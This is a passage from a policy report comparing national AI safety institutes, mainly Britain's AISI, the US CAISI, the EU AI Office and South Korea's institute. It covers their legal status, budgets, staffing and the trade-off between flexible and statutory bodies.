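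Australia's government and British MPs have proposed a similar division of work. But in South Korea, one minister is responsible for both the institute and enforcement, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* pointed out. This makes it easier for the institute to pass findings to the inspectors, but it may also make companies more careful about what they show the institute.

### What each law changed

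| | EU AI Office | South Korea's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Supervising developers of general-purpose models became a legal duty of the Commission | The Act lists six tasks, close to what the institute already did |
| Access to models | The Commission can compel access, mainly once a model is on the EU market | No right of access for the institute, though the ministry can inspect companies and demand data |
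| Budget | No guaranteed sum | The government may fund it |
| Staffing | No guaranteed headcount, but outside experts can carry out evaluations | No guaranteed headcount |
| Speed | The office began work five months before the Act took effect, and two and a half years before the Commission could enforce the rules on models | The institute opened 14 months before the Act took effect |

The AI Act mainly affected access, as no agreement between a developer and AISI gives the British government anything like the access powers in Article 92. South Korea's law changed much less for its institute, although it gave the institute an official list of functions and made public spending on it easier to defend. A minister who closed the institute would also have to explain why an article of the Basic Act was no longer being used. This gives the institute some protection, but the American committee NAIAC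 appears to have been idle since early 2025 despite having a mandatory clause.

Neither law secured money or staff. AISI grew faster than either body on the strength of ministers' decisions alone.

### How long the laws took

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Because the Act applies in phases, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years after the proposal. Britain went from announcing a taskforce to opening AISI in seven months.

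The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models because it regulated AI mostly by use, such as in hiring or medical devices. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the negotiators added the rules for these models that now give the AI Office its main job. A faster legislature might have passed a law in 2022 that left those models out. The long process delayed the law but made it considerably more useful for frontier safety.

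South Korea's timetable was similar. Members of the Assembly introduced the first AI bill in July 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*, nearly four and a half years before the final vote. The elections of April 2024 could have ended the effort. After a subcommittee merged 19 bills into one that November, the Assembly passed it within weeks. Most of the delay came from the parliamentary calendar and competing bills, and a shorter bill that dealt only with the institute might have avoided much of it.

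The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* concluded that the government had made too little progress in 2025 on the detailed rules and committees the Act needed. Academics and companies complained to Financial News that laws of this kind could be out of date by the time they took effect, and that the Act had no provisions for "physical AI", such as robots.

The EU's clearest problem with rigidity came from the dates fixed in its law. Under the AI Act, many duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were to start on 2 August 2026, with those for AI in regulated products following a year later. The technical standards companies needed were late, and business and the American government were pressing for lighter rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months (Park, 2026, *Emulating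 Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*).

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. It moved the two starting dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had spent months not knowing whether to prepare for the old date. A minister running a body like AISI can change its timetable much faster.

The same episode also weakens the case against legislation. The EU amended a long and contested act in about eight months, and added a ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It did not postpone the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The outdated part of the act was a schedule of duties for companies that use AI in everyday decisions, and a law establishing a testing body would not need such a schedule.

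South Korea's Assembly passed amendments to the AI Basic Act on 30 December 2025, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) records, and they became law two days before the Act itself took effect. Many of the amendments offered support, including to start-ups and people who struggle to use AI. Legislators usually agree on such measures more quickly than on new burdens for companies. The science ministry has since opened a formal review of the Act, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

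### Changing the rules without changing the act

Supporters of legislation reply that a well-written act leaves the fast-moving details to rules that officials can revise. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a rule that the law authorises it to adopt. The Parliament or the member states can block the change, normally within three months, but it doesn't require a new law. South Korea puts its threshold in a presidential decree. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gave the draft figure as 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and noted that the minister could set further criteria by public notice.

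The EU also uses a code of practice, which describes how developers can meet the Act's general requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts drafted the code with the AI Office's help, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months after the Act's target date. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. The office can arrange for experts to update the code as testing methods improve.

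These tools work only where the legislature has provided for them. The Commission could have raised the computing threshold by a delegated act, but it needed the Omnibus to move the starting dates for high-risk systems. Legislators therefore have to guess which parts of an act will need changing later.

Delegation can also give a ministry too much room to change a law. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that South Korea's science ministry used its detailed rules to change whom the Basic Act protects. The Act was meant to protect people affected by an AI system, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening program. The ministry's rules shifted the protection towards "users", who can include the employer that bought the program. In Park's view, this narrowed the law and left developers protecting sophisticated business customers who often control the system themselves.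 The presidential council on AI strategy has since called for the legislature to fix the problem by amending the Act.

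## How the budgets compare and what they buy

Britain spends much more on its AI safety institute than any other government whose spending on one is known. AISI's planned budget for 2026–27 is £60 million (about $80 million), eight times what Congress appropriated for the American centre and more than ten times what Australia or Canada spends on its institute in a year.

The table converts sterling at $1.34, the rate Hürriyet Daily News used when it reported October's £120 million increase as $161 million. It converts the Australian and Canadian dollars at a round 70 US cents each and the rupee at the 2024 rate of about 83 to the US dollar. Because these rates are approximate, small differences between countries mean little. "Missing" means that this comparison lacks a figure, though the government may have published one.

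| | Announced total | Years covered | Amount a year | US$ million a year | US$ per resident | Staff | How firm the money is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £240m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60m | 80 | 1.17 | Over 100 technical staff | Planned for four years, voted annually |
| US | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | $10m | 10 | 0.03 | Missing | Renewed each year |
| Australia | A$29.8m | 2025–26 to 2028–29 | A$10.5m in 2026–27 | 7.4 | 0.26 | Missing | Ongoing at about A$8m, voted annually |
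| Canada | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | C$10m on average | 7.0 | 0.17 | Missing | Five-year commitment |
| India | ₹204.6m, including other safety work | Five years from 2024 | ₹41m on average | 0.5 | Under 0.001 | Missing | Five-year programme |
| South Korea | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | About 30 planned | The law permits funding but does not require it |
| Japan | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
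| Singapore | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| EU | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | No guaranteed sum |

The table excludes the £120 million that Britain promised AISI in October 2026 and the C$50 million that Canada promised its institute in June, because neither government said how many years the money covers.

The British figures come from the research plans that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025. AISI had £66 million in 2025–26, and the £240 million covers the following four years at £60 million a year. According to a footnote, the money was meant to maintain current operations, but the budget was to fall by 9% and then stay flat. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices. Some of October's increase will therefore make up for a decline the government had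 already planned. If the new money covers three years, AISI will have about £100 million a year.

Spending per resident shows how much a country is willing to pay, but it is a poor measure of what its institute can do. Australia spends almost nine times as much per person as the United States, but evaluating a model costs about the same whether a country has 28 million people or 340 million, so the American centre can still afford more tests.

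### The ratio between AISI and CAISI

Transformer wrote in July 2026 that AISI had "almost six times" CAISI's funding. Mint instead compared an annual British budget of £66 million with $10 million for the American centre, which implies a ratio of about nine. Both use the same British figure, but they count the American money differently:

£66 million × 1.34 = $88.4 million

$88.4 million ÷ $10 million = 8.8

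$88.4 million ÷ ($10 million + $5 million) = 5.9

The additional $5 million is half of a two-year, $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced the award that July. Haley Stevens, a Democratic member of Congress, called it a "one-time grant" in comments to FedScoop, but Transformer called it a loan.

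NIST's money from the Technology Modernization Fund is probably better described as a loan. In February 2024 the fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Under that rule, NIST would have to repay at least $5 million.

Assigning half the award to fiscal 2026 is also doubtful. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for IT modernisation in 2025 and none in 2026. GSA runs the fund, so the transfer was probably part of the award. The centre could have saved some of the money for 2026, but $15 million is at best an estimate of what it had available to spend that year. The ratio of nine is a better guide to regular annual funding, or eight if we use the $11 million that NIST gives as the centre's existing budget.

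The gap could narrow in 2027. In its submission, NIST requests $27 million for the centre, while the slides by Gates and Szakal list $28 million. The higher figure probably includes a $0.9 million inflation adjustment that was meant for NIST's whole AI programme. AISI's planned £60 million would be three times an American budget of $27 million, and four times the $20 million a year in the House bill reported by Roll Call.

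Congress had not agreed to any increase by early December. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reported that lawmakers had passed none of the regular 2027 spending bills by the start of the fiscal year. A stopgap was funding military construction until 11 December, mostly at 2026 levels. If it applies to NIST in the same way, the centre will get no more money until then at the earliest.

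### Common errors in quoted budgets

The easiest mistake is to treat a multi-year total as an annual budget. Comparing Britain's four-year £240 million with America's $10 million a year gives a ratio of 32, when the annual ratio is eight or nine. Official announcements can encourage this mistake. A UK government press release gave yearly budgets for the research agency ARIA and, three points later, a four-year total for AISI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had earlier reported the £240 million as part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan. The House bill for CAISI could cause the same confusion because its $20 million a year for six years totals $120 million.

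Writers also report a parent agency's funding as the institute's own. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on Granted AI's company blog, claimed that CAISI had received $55 million for 2026. The wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ shows that this was the minimum for all of NIST's AI research and that CAISI's share was at most $10 million, a figure the post mentions further down. The wrong figure makes AISI's budget look only 1.6 times as large as CAISI's.

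Some of NIST's other AI work helps the centre, so an analyst could reasonably include it when comparing national spending on AI measurement. The British total would then need to include similar work outside AISI.

An appropriation also differs from what an agency spends. Congress gave NIST's AI programme $51 million for fiscal 2025, but the agency committed only $38.2 million that year. The programme had 81 positions and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. A larger appropriation does not immediately produce more tests if the agency cannot hire fast enough.

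Grants also complicate the comparison, because two institutes with equal budgets can have very different testing capacity if one gives more of its money to outside researchers. More than half of the Canadian institute's original C$50 million goes to CIFAR for outside research. AISI also funds outside work, and the UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. Outside researchers may develop methods that an institute lacks the time to invent, but they are not available to test an unreleased model at short notice.

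Help in kind is the hardest to value. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* said in its summary that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab would receive a £200 million investment. But the government had promised £100 million in cash, and the £200 million was the maximum value of credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. Such credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value, and the lab cannot use them to pay staff. HM Treasury listed the credits under the lab, separately from AISI's £120 million.

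The budgets of AISI and CAISI understate their resources by an unknown amount, because both institutes also get help that the budgets leave out. The British government promised AISI priority access to public supercomputers, and American security agencies have lent specialists for tests. An institute also saves money if a developer lets it use a model for free.

Comparisons can also overstate AISI's budget by counting money for other AI security work. techUK put the AI security measures in the October Budget at more than £415 million, of which £120 million was for AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also listed £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit's work could overlap with AISI's, but its funding is separate.

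### Salaries, computing and secure facilities

The American budget request for an extra $16 million is unusually detailed. The money would pay for 34 posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offence. NIST planned salaries of $143,913 for most specialists and $169,279 for the more senior ones. AISI advertised its top research jobs at about £145,000 ($194,000), roughly 15% above the higher American figure. Kratsios and others have pointed out that AI companies can easily pay more than either government.

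Even so, salaries would use less than a quarter of the American increase in its first year:

| Use of the extra money in fiscal 2027 | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Salaries | 3.7 |
| Benefits | 1.4 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services from outside government | 2.1 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.9 |
| Equipment | 1.8 |
| Grants and subsidies | 0.8 |
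| Everything else | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **16.1** |

The salary figure is based on posts being filled for an average of three quarters of the year. If they were filled all year, salaries would cost $4.9 million.

A rough calculation for Britain gives a similar share. If AISI had 100 technical staff and paid each of them £145,000, their salaries would cost £14.5 million, or 22% of the 2025–26 budget. Most of them earn less, but the calculation leaves out pensions and the pay of policy and administrative staff. Raising each technical salary by £50,000 would cost about £5 million a year before pensions and tax. AISI could probably find that money within its budget, but it would need permission to exceed civil service pay limits, so more money alone would not close the gap with industry pay.

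Computing costs rise quickly because testers repeat tasks many times. One full run of the cyber tests on o1 could require up to 40,000 messages:

40 challenges × 10 attempts × 100 messages = 40,000 messages

The testers ran the full set more than once, and those runs covered only one subject on one model. Tests of newer agents can take much longer. An institute that can't afford enough computing has to make fewer attempts or use easier tasks, which makes it more likely to underestimate what a model can do.

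Tests that use secret information also require secure rooms and computers, and staff with security clearance. DSIT's plans list AISI's budget as a single figure, so they don't show how much it spends on these. The American centre can use other agencies' classified facilities, which is a considerable saving for an organisation of its size.

Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its money. On those figures, AISI had up to twice as much money per employee. Higher pay may explain some of the difference, but grants and computing could account for much of it.

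### Whether larger budgets produce more

The number of evaluations does not show that a larger budget produces more. DSIT said in July 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, while CAISI claimed more than 40 evaluations by May. Both counts cover several years, and an institute can evaluate the same model more than once. A quick test of a public model and several weeks' work on an unreleased one each count as one evaluation. It would therefore be misleading to divide each count by one year's budget, which would make CAISI look about twelve times as productive as AISI.

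NIST has set targets for published reports on frontier models. It planned to publish eight in 2027 with the extra $16 million and four without it. The gap would grow to twelve against five by 2029. In 2027, each additional report would appear to cost $4 million:

$16 million ÷ 4 additional reports = $4 million per report

That overstates the cost, because $11 million of the increase is for rapid tests, and some of their results may stay secret. Still, the targets show that NIST expected more money to produce more published work.

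But the centre cannot meet either target unless the administration lets it publish again. FedScoop's figures show that its appropriation had not fallen, so a lack of money does not explain why the reports stopped.

There is better evidence that AISI has more influence. Developers have credited it in their safety documents with finding weaknesses, and DSIT reports that its open-source Inspect software has become an international reference point for AI evaluations. More staff and computing probably helped with both. AISI is also unusually well connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work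 at OpenAI. Yet there is little sign that officials relied on the centre's tests when they made the decisions on Mythos.

Political support could explain both AISI's budget and its influence, since a prime minister who values an institute is likely to fund it well and listen to it. Success can also attract money. When techUK lobbied for a larger AISI budget, it cited the institute's technical expertise and international influence. A simple comparison of Britain and the United States cannot separate these effects.

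There is little evidence on staff departures, and most of it concerns directors. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, one of whom the White House removed. AISI also changed directors between September 2025 and September 2026, but it kept its funding and had grown to more than 100 technical staff by March. Applicants may therefore care about political stability as well as salary.

AISI could not get access to Mythos 5.1 even with a large budget. For the smallest institutes, money is a more immediate limit. Australia's institute has about A$8 million a year, so it would have to leave some tests to others even if it had full access to a new model.

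## What flexibility and permanence each buy

A government can start a flexible institute quickly, change its work by announcement and close it without a vote. A statute makes an institute harder to close or redirect, but takes longer to pass and amend. Research on American agencies suggests that those founded by statute are about half as likely to close in any given year. Whether that protection is worth the rigidity depends on how hostile a future government might be and how often the institute's tasks need to change.

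### The case for a flexible body

Speed is the easiest advantage of a flexible body to demonstrate. Britain opened AISI seven months after announcing the taskforce, whereas the AI bill that lawyers had expected since 2024 had still not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. But a government can set up the body first and legislate later, as the EU and South Korea did, so speed is a poor reason never to pass a law. The danger is that ministers lose interest in legislating once the body is running, as they did with the statute they had promised CDEI.

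A flexible mandate also suits a field that changes every few months. At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned MPs that AI systems might soon develop with little or no human involvement. The government said in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and share its expertise with other countries, tasks that needed no legislation.

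Ministers can remove tasks as easily as they can add them. The British government dropped bias from AISI's remit, and the Trump administration stopped CAISI publishing its assessments. A law could let ministers add tasks freely but require a vote, or at least a published explanation, before they remove one.

Easy closure limits the harm from a bad design, though it usually saves less money than ministers hope. *When should public bodies exist?* (Gill and Dalton, 2023) reviewed what happened after the British government abolished or rebadged nearly 300 public bodies between 2010 and 2015. Relatively few of their functions ended, because the government mostly merged bodies or moved the work into departments. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, estimated administrative savings of about £800 million in the first three years, a small share of the bodies' total budgets. It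 also warned that the public might lose sight of the work without separate accounts and performance figures. If a government closed its AI institute, the testing would probably continue somewhere less visible.

Companies may be more open with a body that cannot punish them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credited CAISI with rigorous evaluations and strong credibility with industry, despite its small budget. But voluntary cooperation lasts only as long as it suits the company and its government, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. The threat of a law may also be partly why companies cooperate, as OpenAI did with Canada's institute.

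### The case for a statute

Supporters of a statute mainly want the institute to survive elections. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged Congress to authorise a testing agency permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. AISI and the American institute have both outlasted a change of government without a statute, which opponents can cite as evidence, but these are only two cases in about three years. An institute that depends on a minister's support could also disappear without an election. Fraser pointed out that Australia spent two and a half years consulting on its mandatory guardrails, and that the proposal "evaporated" when a new minister took over within the same government.

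An act can also stop ministers from rewriting the institute's mandate without the legislature, if it lists the institute's tasks. A general mission would leave ministers free to drop almost anything, but a detailed list goes out of date. Better drafting can reduce this problem but not remove it, because the clauses that protect a mandate also make it rigid.

The argument that a statute helps with hiring is weaker. A specialist considering a job at an institute may worry about its future, but will probably care more about the length of the contract and the budget behind it. AISI recruited well without a statute. CAISI would still depend on annual appropriations if it had one, and the Federation of American Scientists already calls the centre's funding precarious.

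Independence is a better reason to legislate. *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation*, an article from the American think tank AEI, argues that independence helps governments keep their promises, because they are often tempted to change the rules after companies have invested. An AI company takes a similar risk when it hands over an unreleased model, since it has to trust officials not to misuse its secrets or the test results in a political dispute. But the article also notes that no agency is fully insulated. The US Federal Communications Commission is independent by statute, but its autonomy in practice still varies with politics.

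Legislation lets parliament debate the mandate and require regular reports. Distance from ministers may also help scrutiny. Research cited by Gill and Dalton found that Britain's Border Force responded less to parliamentary committees after it became part of the Home Office. However, a government can put an institute at arm's length without an act, and British committees have repeatedly questioned AISI, which has no statutory basis.

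Guaranteed access to models requires a law, but that law can put a duty on companies without changing the institute's own status. Access may achieve little if officials ignore the results. Transformer wrote that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies "is legally obliged to listen" to CAISI's experts. A law on access would therefore be more useful if it also required someone to respond to the findings.

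### How long American agencies last

The best evidence on agency survival comes from David Lewis, a political scientist who studied American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The first of his two studies, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002), lists 426 agencies from the federal government's official manual and records when each began and ended. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. Either way, most of the agencies closed, contrary to the common belief that government agencies almost never do.

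Lewis estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. He used a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each characteristic of the agency and its political surroundings. The coefficient for creation by statute was −0.73 in one version of the model, which gives a factor of

e^(−0.73) ≈ 0.48

An agency founded by statute was about half as likely to end in a given year as a similar one founded by executive action. The risk of termination was about two-thirds higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress.

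The second study, Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, looked at several kinds of protection from the president. The median agency in the data had lasted ten years. Statutory agencies were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive for 15 years, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive for 50. Other protections also helped:

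| Protection | Chance of surviving 50 years with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the president's normal budget review | About 60% | 20% |
| Fixed terms for the agency's leaders | About 35% | 25% |

The result for fixed terms is the statistically weaker of the two. Only 39 agencies were exempt from normal budget review, and many were government corporations or belonged to Congress or the courts, so they are a poor guide to a small testing centre.

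Lewis suggested that protected agencies last because they are harder to close and because they tend to follow policies that Congress likes, which gives it less reason to close them. The second explanation matters for Britain and Australia, where the government usually controls the lower house and can repeal an act more easily than an American president can. Lewis cited Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argued that governments in such systems protect a policy better by giving many groups a stake in it. AISI already has some of that protection because companies, foreign institutes and the prime minister use its work.

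These findings are difficult to apply to AI institutes for several other reasons. Lewis left out advisory committees, research institutions and offices too small to appear in the manual. AI safety institutes resemble research institutions, and some are small units inside larger agencies. Lewis controlled for an agency's size, type of work and political origins, but Congress may still have chosen to legislate for the agencies that were likely to last anyway.

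Lewis's definition of termination causes another problem. He did not count an agency as terminated if the government only renamed it or moved it whole, but he did count it if its name, location and functions had all changed. AISI has a new name and a new department, and its remit no longer includes bias. A researcher who applied the definition strictly might record it as terminated in 2026, although it had more staff and money than ever. Under the same definition, CAISI would count as surviving throughout the halt in publishing.

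### Whether AISI passes the British tests

Since 2010 the British government has used three tests to decide whether a public body should exist at arm's length from ministers. Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies* says that a new body must meet at least one of them. They ask whether the function:

- is technical and needs outside expertise
- needs "absolute political impartiality", and needs the public to see it
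- has to establish facts or figures independently of ministers

AISI clearly meets the test of expertise. It also has a strong case on the third test, independence from ministers, because a model's evaluation results should be the same whether or not ministers hope to sign a deal with the developer. Its case for needing absolute impartiality is more mixed, because its testing should be impartial but it also briefs the prime minister and depends on ministers to negotiate access with Washington.

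Even if a proposed body passes a test, the guidance allows it only as a "last resort", when there is no viable alternative. In *Arms Length Bodies*, Turley (2026) confirmed for the government in March that this was still the policy. A department must first ask whether it could do the work itself. AISI's record suggests that it can, which counts against giving AISI more independence. This rule might have been an obstacle to the government's 2024 promise to make AISI an arm's-length body, though there is no evidence that ministers rejected the idea for that reason.

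Gill and Dalton wanted to drop the "last resort" rule and choose whichever structure works best. They proposed three replacement tests, and AISI's results would be less one-sided:

- **Effectiveness:** AISI already works well inside government, but separating it from officials who promote AI could make its findings more credible.
- **Independence:** The case is good for testing and publishing. It is poor for negotiations over access, which need regular help from ministers.
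- **Cost:** A separate body would need its own board, accounts and support staff. The benefits would have to justify these costs and the disruption of moving.

On balance, their tests favour moving the laboratory to arm's length while leaving diplomacy and policy with ministers. The laboratory could become an executive agency, which has its own chief executive and publishes its own accounts but remains legally part of a department. Ministers can set one up without an act of Parliament. Separate accounts would clear up much of the confusion about AISI's budget, but Gill and Dalton warned that some executive agencies are now too close to their departments to have much independence.

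Any change of status would also have a practical drawback. Under the guidance, new arm's-length bodies should be at least 60 miles from central London unless they have an "unequivocal business need" to be there. AISI could probably show such a need, but it might lose staff over the location while it made its case.

### An illustration of the trade-off

The choice between a flexible body and a statutory one comes down to a comparison of two expected losses. A statute is worth its cost if

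(p₀ − p₁) × L > q × D

Here p₀ is the chance that a government harmfully closes or redirects a flexible institute over the next five years, and p₁ is the same chance for a statutory one. L is the loss if that happens, and q is the chance that the mandate needs a change that only the legislature can make. D is the loss from waiting for that change. L and D are measured in years of the institute's work.

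The numbers below are invented. In both cases a statute halves the risk, in line with Lewis's finding, which may overstate the effect outside the United States.

| | Hostile politics, fairly stable tasks | Friendly politics, fast-changing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a statute | 40% | 10% |
| Risk with a statute | 20% | 5% |
| Loss if it happens | 3 years | 3 years |
| **Benefit of the statute** | **0.20 × 3 = 0.60** | **0.05 × 3 = 0.15** |
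| Chance the mandate needs a new act | 50% | 80% |
| Cost of delay | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| **Cost of the statute** | **0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25** | **0.80 × 1 = 0.80** |
| Better choice | Statute | Flexible body |

The harder case, which may be closest to the American situation, combines hostile politics with fast-changing tasks. The benefit of a statutory body is then 0.60 and the disadvantage 0.80, so the flexible body is the better choice despite its high political risk.

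A broader act changes this result. Suppose the act establishes the institute but lets ministers set most of its tasks, so that the chance of needing a new act falls from 80% to 10% and the expected loss from the statute falls to 0.10. Ministers could then redirect the institute more easily, so suppose the act also gives half as much protection. The statute is still clearly worthwhile if politics are hostile, because the benefit is 0.30, but if they are friendly the benefit is 0.075, slightly less than the loss.

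The formula leaves out the time it takes to pass the original act and any benefit from compulsory access to models. People will also disagree about which changes are harmful. Some would see the removal of bias from AISI's remit as a loss, others as a sensible decision to specialise.

### Permanence in practice

The table scores each body on the four kinds of permanence. A strong score for legal existence means that an act requires the body to exist, and a partial score means that an act only permits it or gives its tasks to the host. A strong score for funding means that the government has announced at least four years of money for the institute itself, however small the sum. The scores for independence are the most subjective.

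| | Legal existence | Independence from ministers | Multi-year funding | Compulsory powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Weak | Weak | Strong | None |
| US CAISI | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Australia | Weak | Weak | Strong | None |
| Canada | Weak | Partial, through outside research | Strong | None |
| Japan | Weak | Weak | Unknown | None |
| Singapore | Weak | Partial, through its university | Unknown | None |
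| India | Weak | Weak | Partial | None |
| EU AI Office | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| South Korea | Partial | Weak | Weak | None |
| NAIAC, for comparison | Strong | Partial | None | None |

No body has a strong score in more than one column, and none has a strong score for independence.

No government in the table has closed an AI institute, so these cases cannot show whether a statute protects one from closure. The advisory bodies offer a little evidence, since the AI Council and CDEI's board had no statute and closed, while NAIAC has one and still exists. This fits Lewis's findings, although the statute does not seem to have kept NAIAC active.

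Australia and Canada announced funding over periods similar to Britain's, but only Britain's AISI has clearly built a large testing team. A longer funding commitment helps with planning, but the amount of money probably matters more.

Some evidence suggests that flexible bodies adapt faster. Kyle added a crime team to AISI with one announcement, while the EU needed about eight months to change the dates in its AI Act. The evidence on cooperation is less clear. The AI Office generally sees models later than AISI does, but this is partly because of the Act's definitions, and three leading developers signed the EU's voluntary code despite the threat of fines.

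### Designs between the two

A short founding statute could require the government to maintain an institute that evaluates advanced models, and let ministers set its other tasks in a published document. The illustration suggests this would be most useful where a future government might be hostile to the institute. NAIAC's experience shows that the statute should also include minimum duties, such as filling the director's post within a fixed time and publishing most results.

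The act could give the director a fixed term, though Lewis's results suggest only a modest benefit. A board needs more careful design, because in his data, agencies with a single head were about three times as likely to survive for 50 years as those run by commissions. Commissions did much better if their members had fixed terms and came from both parties.

Review and expiry clauses both make a government reconsider an institute's design. If the government does nothing, the institute survives a missed review but loses its legal basis at an expiry date, so a hostile government could end it without winning a vote. Lewis found that agencies designed to be temporary were roughly four times as likely to end in a given year as others. Some of that is what their founders intended, but the finding is still a reason not to put an expiry date on an institute that is supposed to last.

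For the institute itself, a review is safer than an expiry date. New British arm's-length bodies have their first review about 18 to 24 months after they start work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)*. An expiry date makes more sense for a technical rule, such as a computing threshold, which may become useless within a few years.

**A multi-year funding agreement** can protect an institute's money without a founding act. It works best if the institute is a separate legal body or belongs to one, like Singapore's university centre, because a ministry cannot sign an enforceable contract with its own team. Canada's agreement with CIFAR, for example, covers only outside research. For a team like AISI, the nearest equivalent is a published budget for each year and a requirement that ministers tell parliament the reason for any cut. Parliament could still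 refuse the money, but ministers would find it harder to reduce the budget quietly.

British MPs and the Australian government favour pairing an institute that provides evidence with a regulator that enforces the law. The institute can then stay flexible while the law sets companies' duties. SCL reported that the Commons committee wanted a new assessment whenever a model's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. That rule should go out of date more slowly than a list of particular tests, because the institute could choose new methods as models improve.

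The campaign group ControlAI prefers to make AISI itself the regulator. A single body would avoid competition for scarce specialists and could act on its findings immediately. But it would put AISI's working relationship with developers at risk, which is a good reason to keep the regulator separate.

If the regulator is separate from the institute, it may ignore the institute's findings. The law could address this by requiring the regulator to answer serious findings within a set period and publish its reasons where security allows. The law should also require ministers to maintain a qualified evaluator, which Australia's plan does not yet do.
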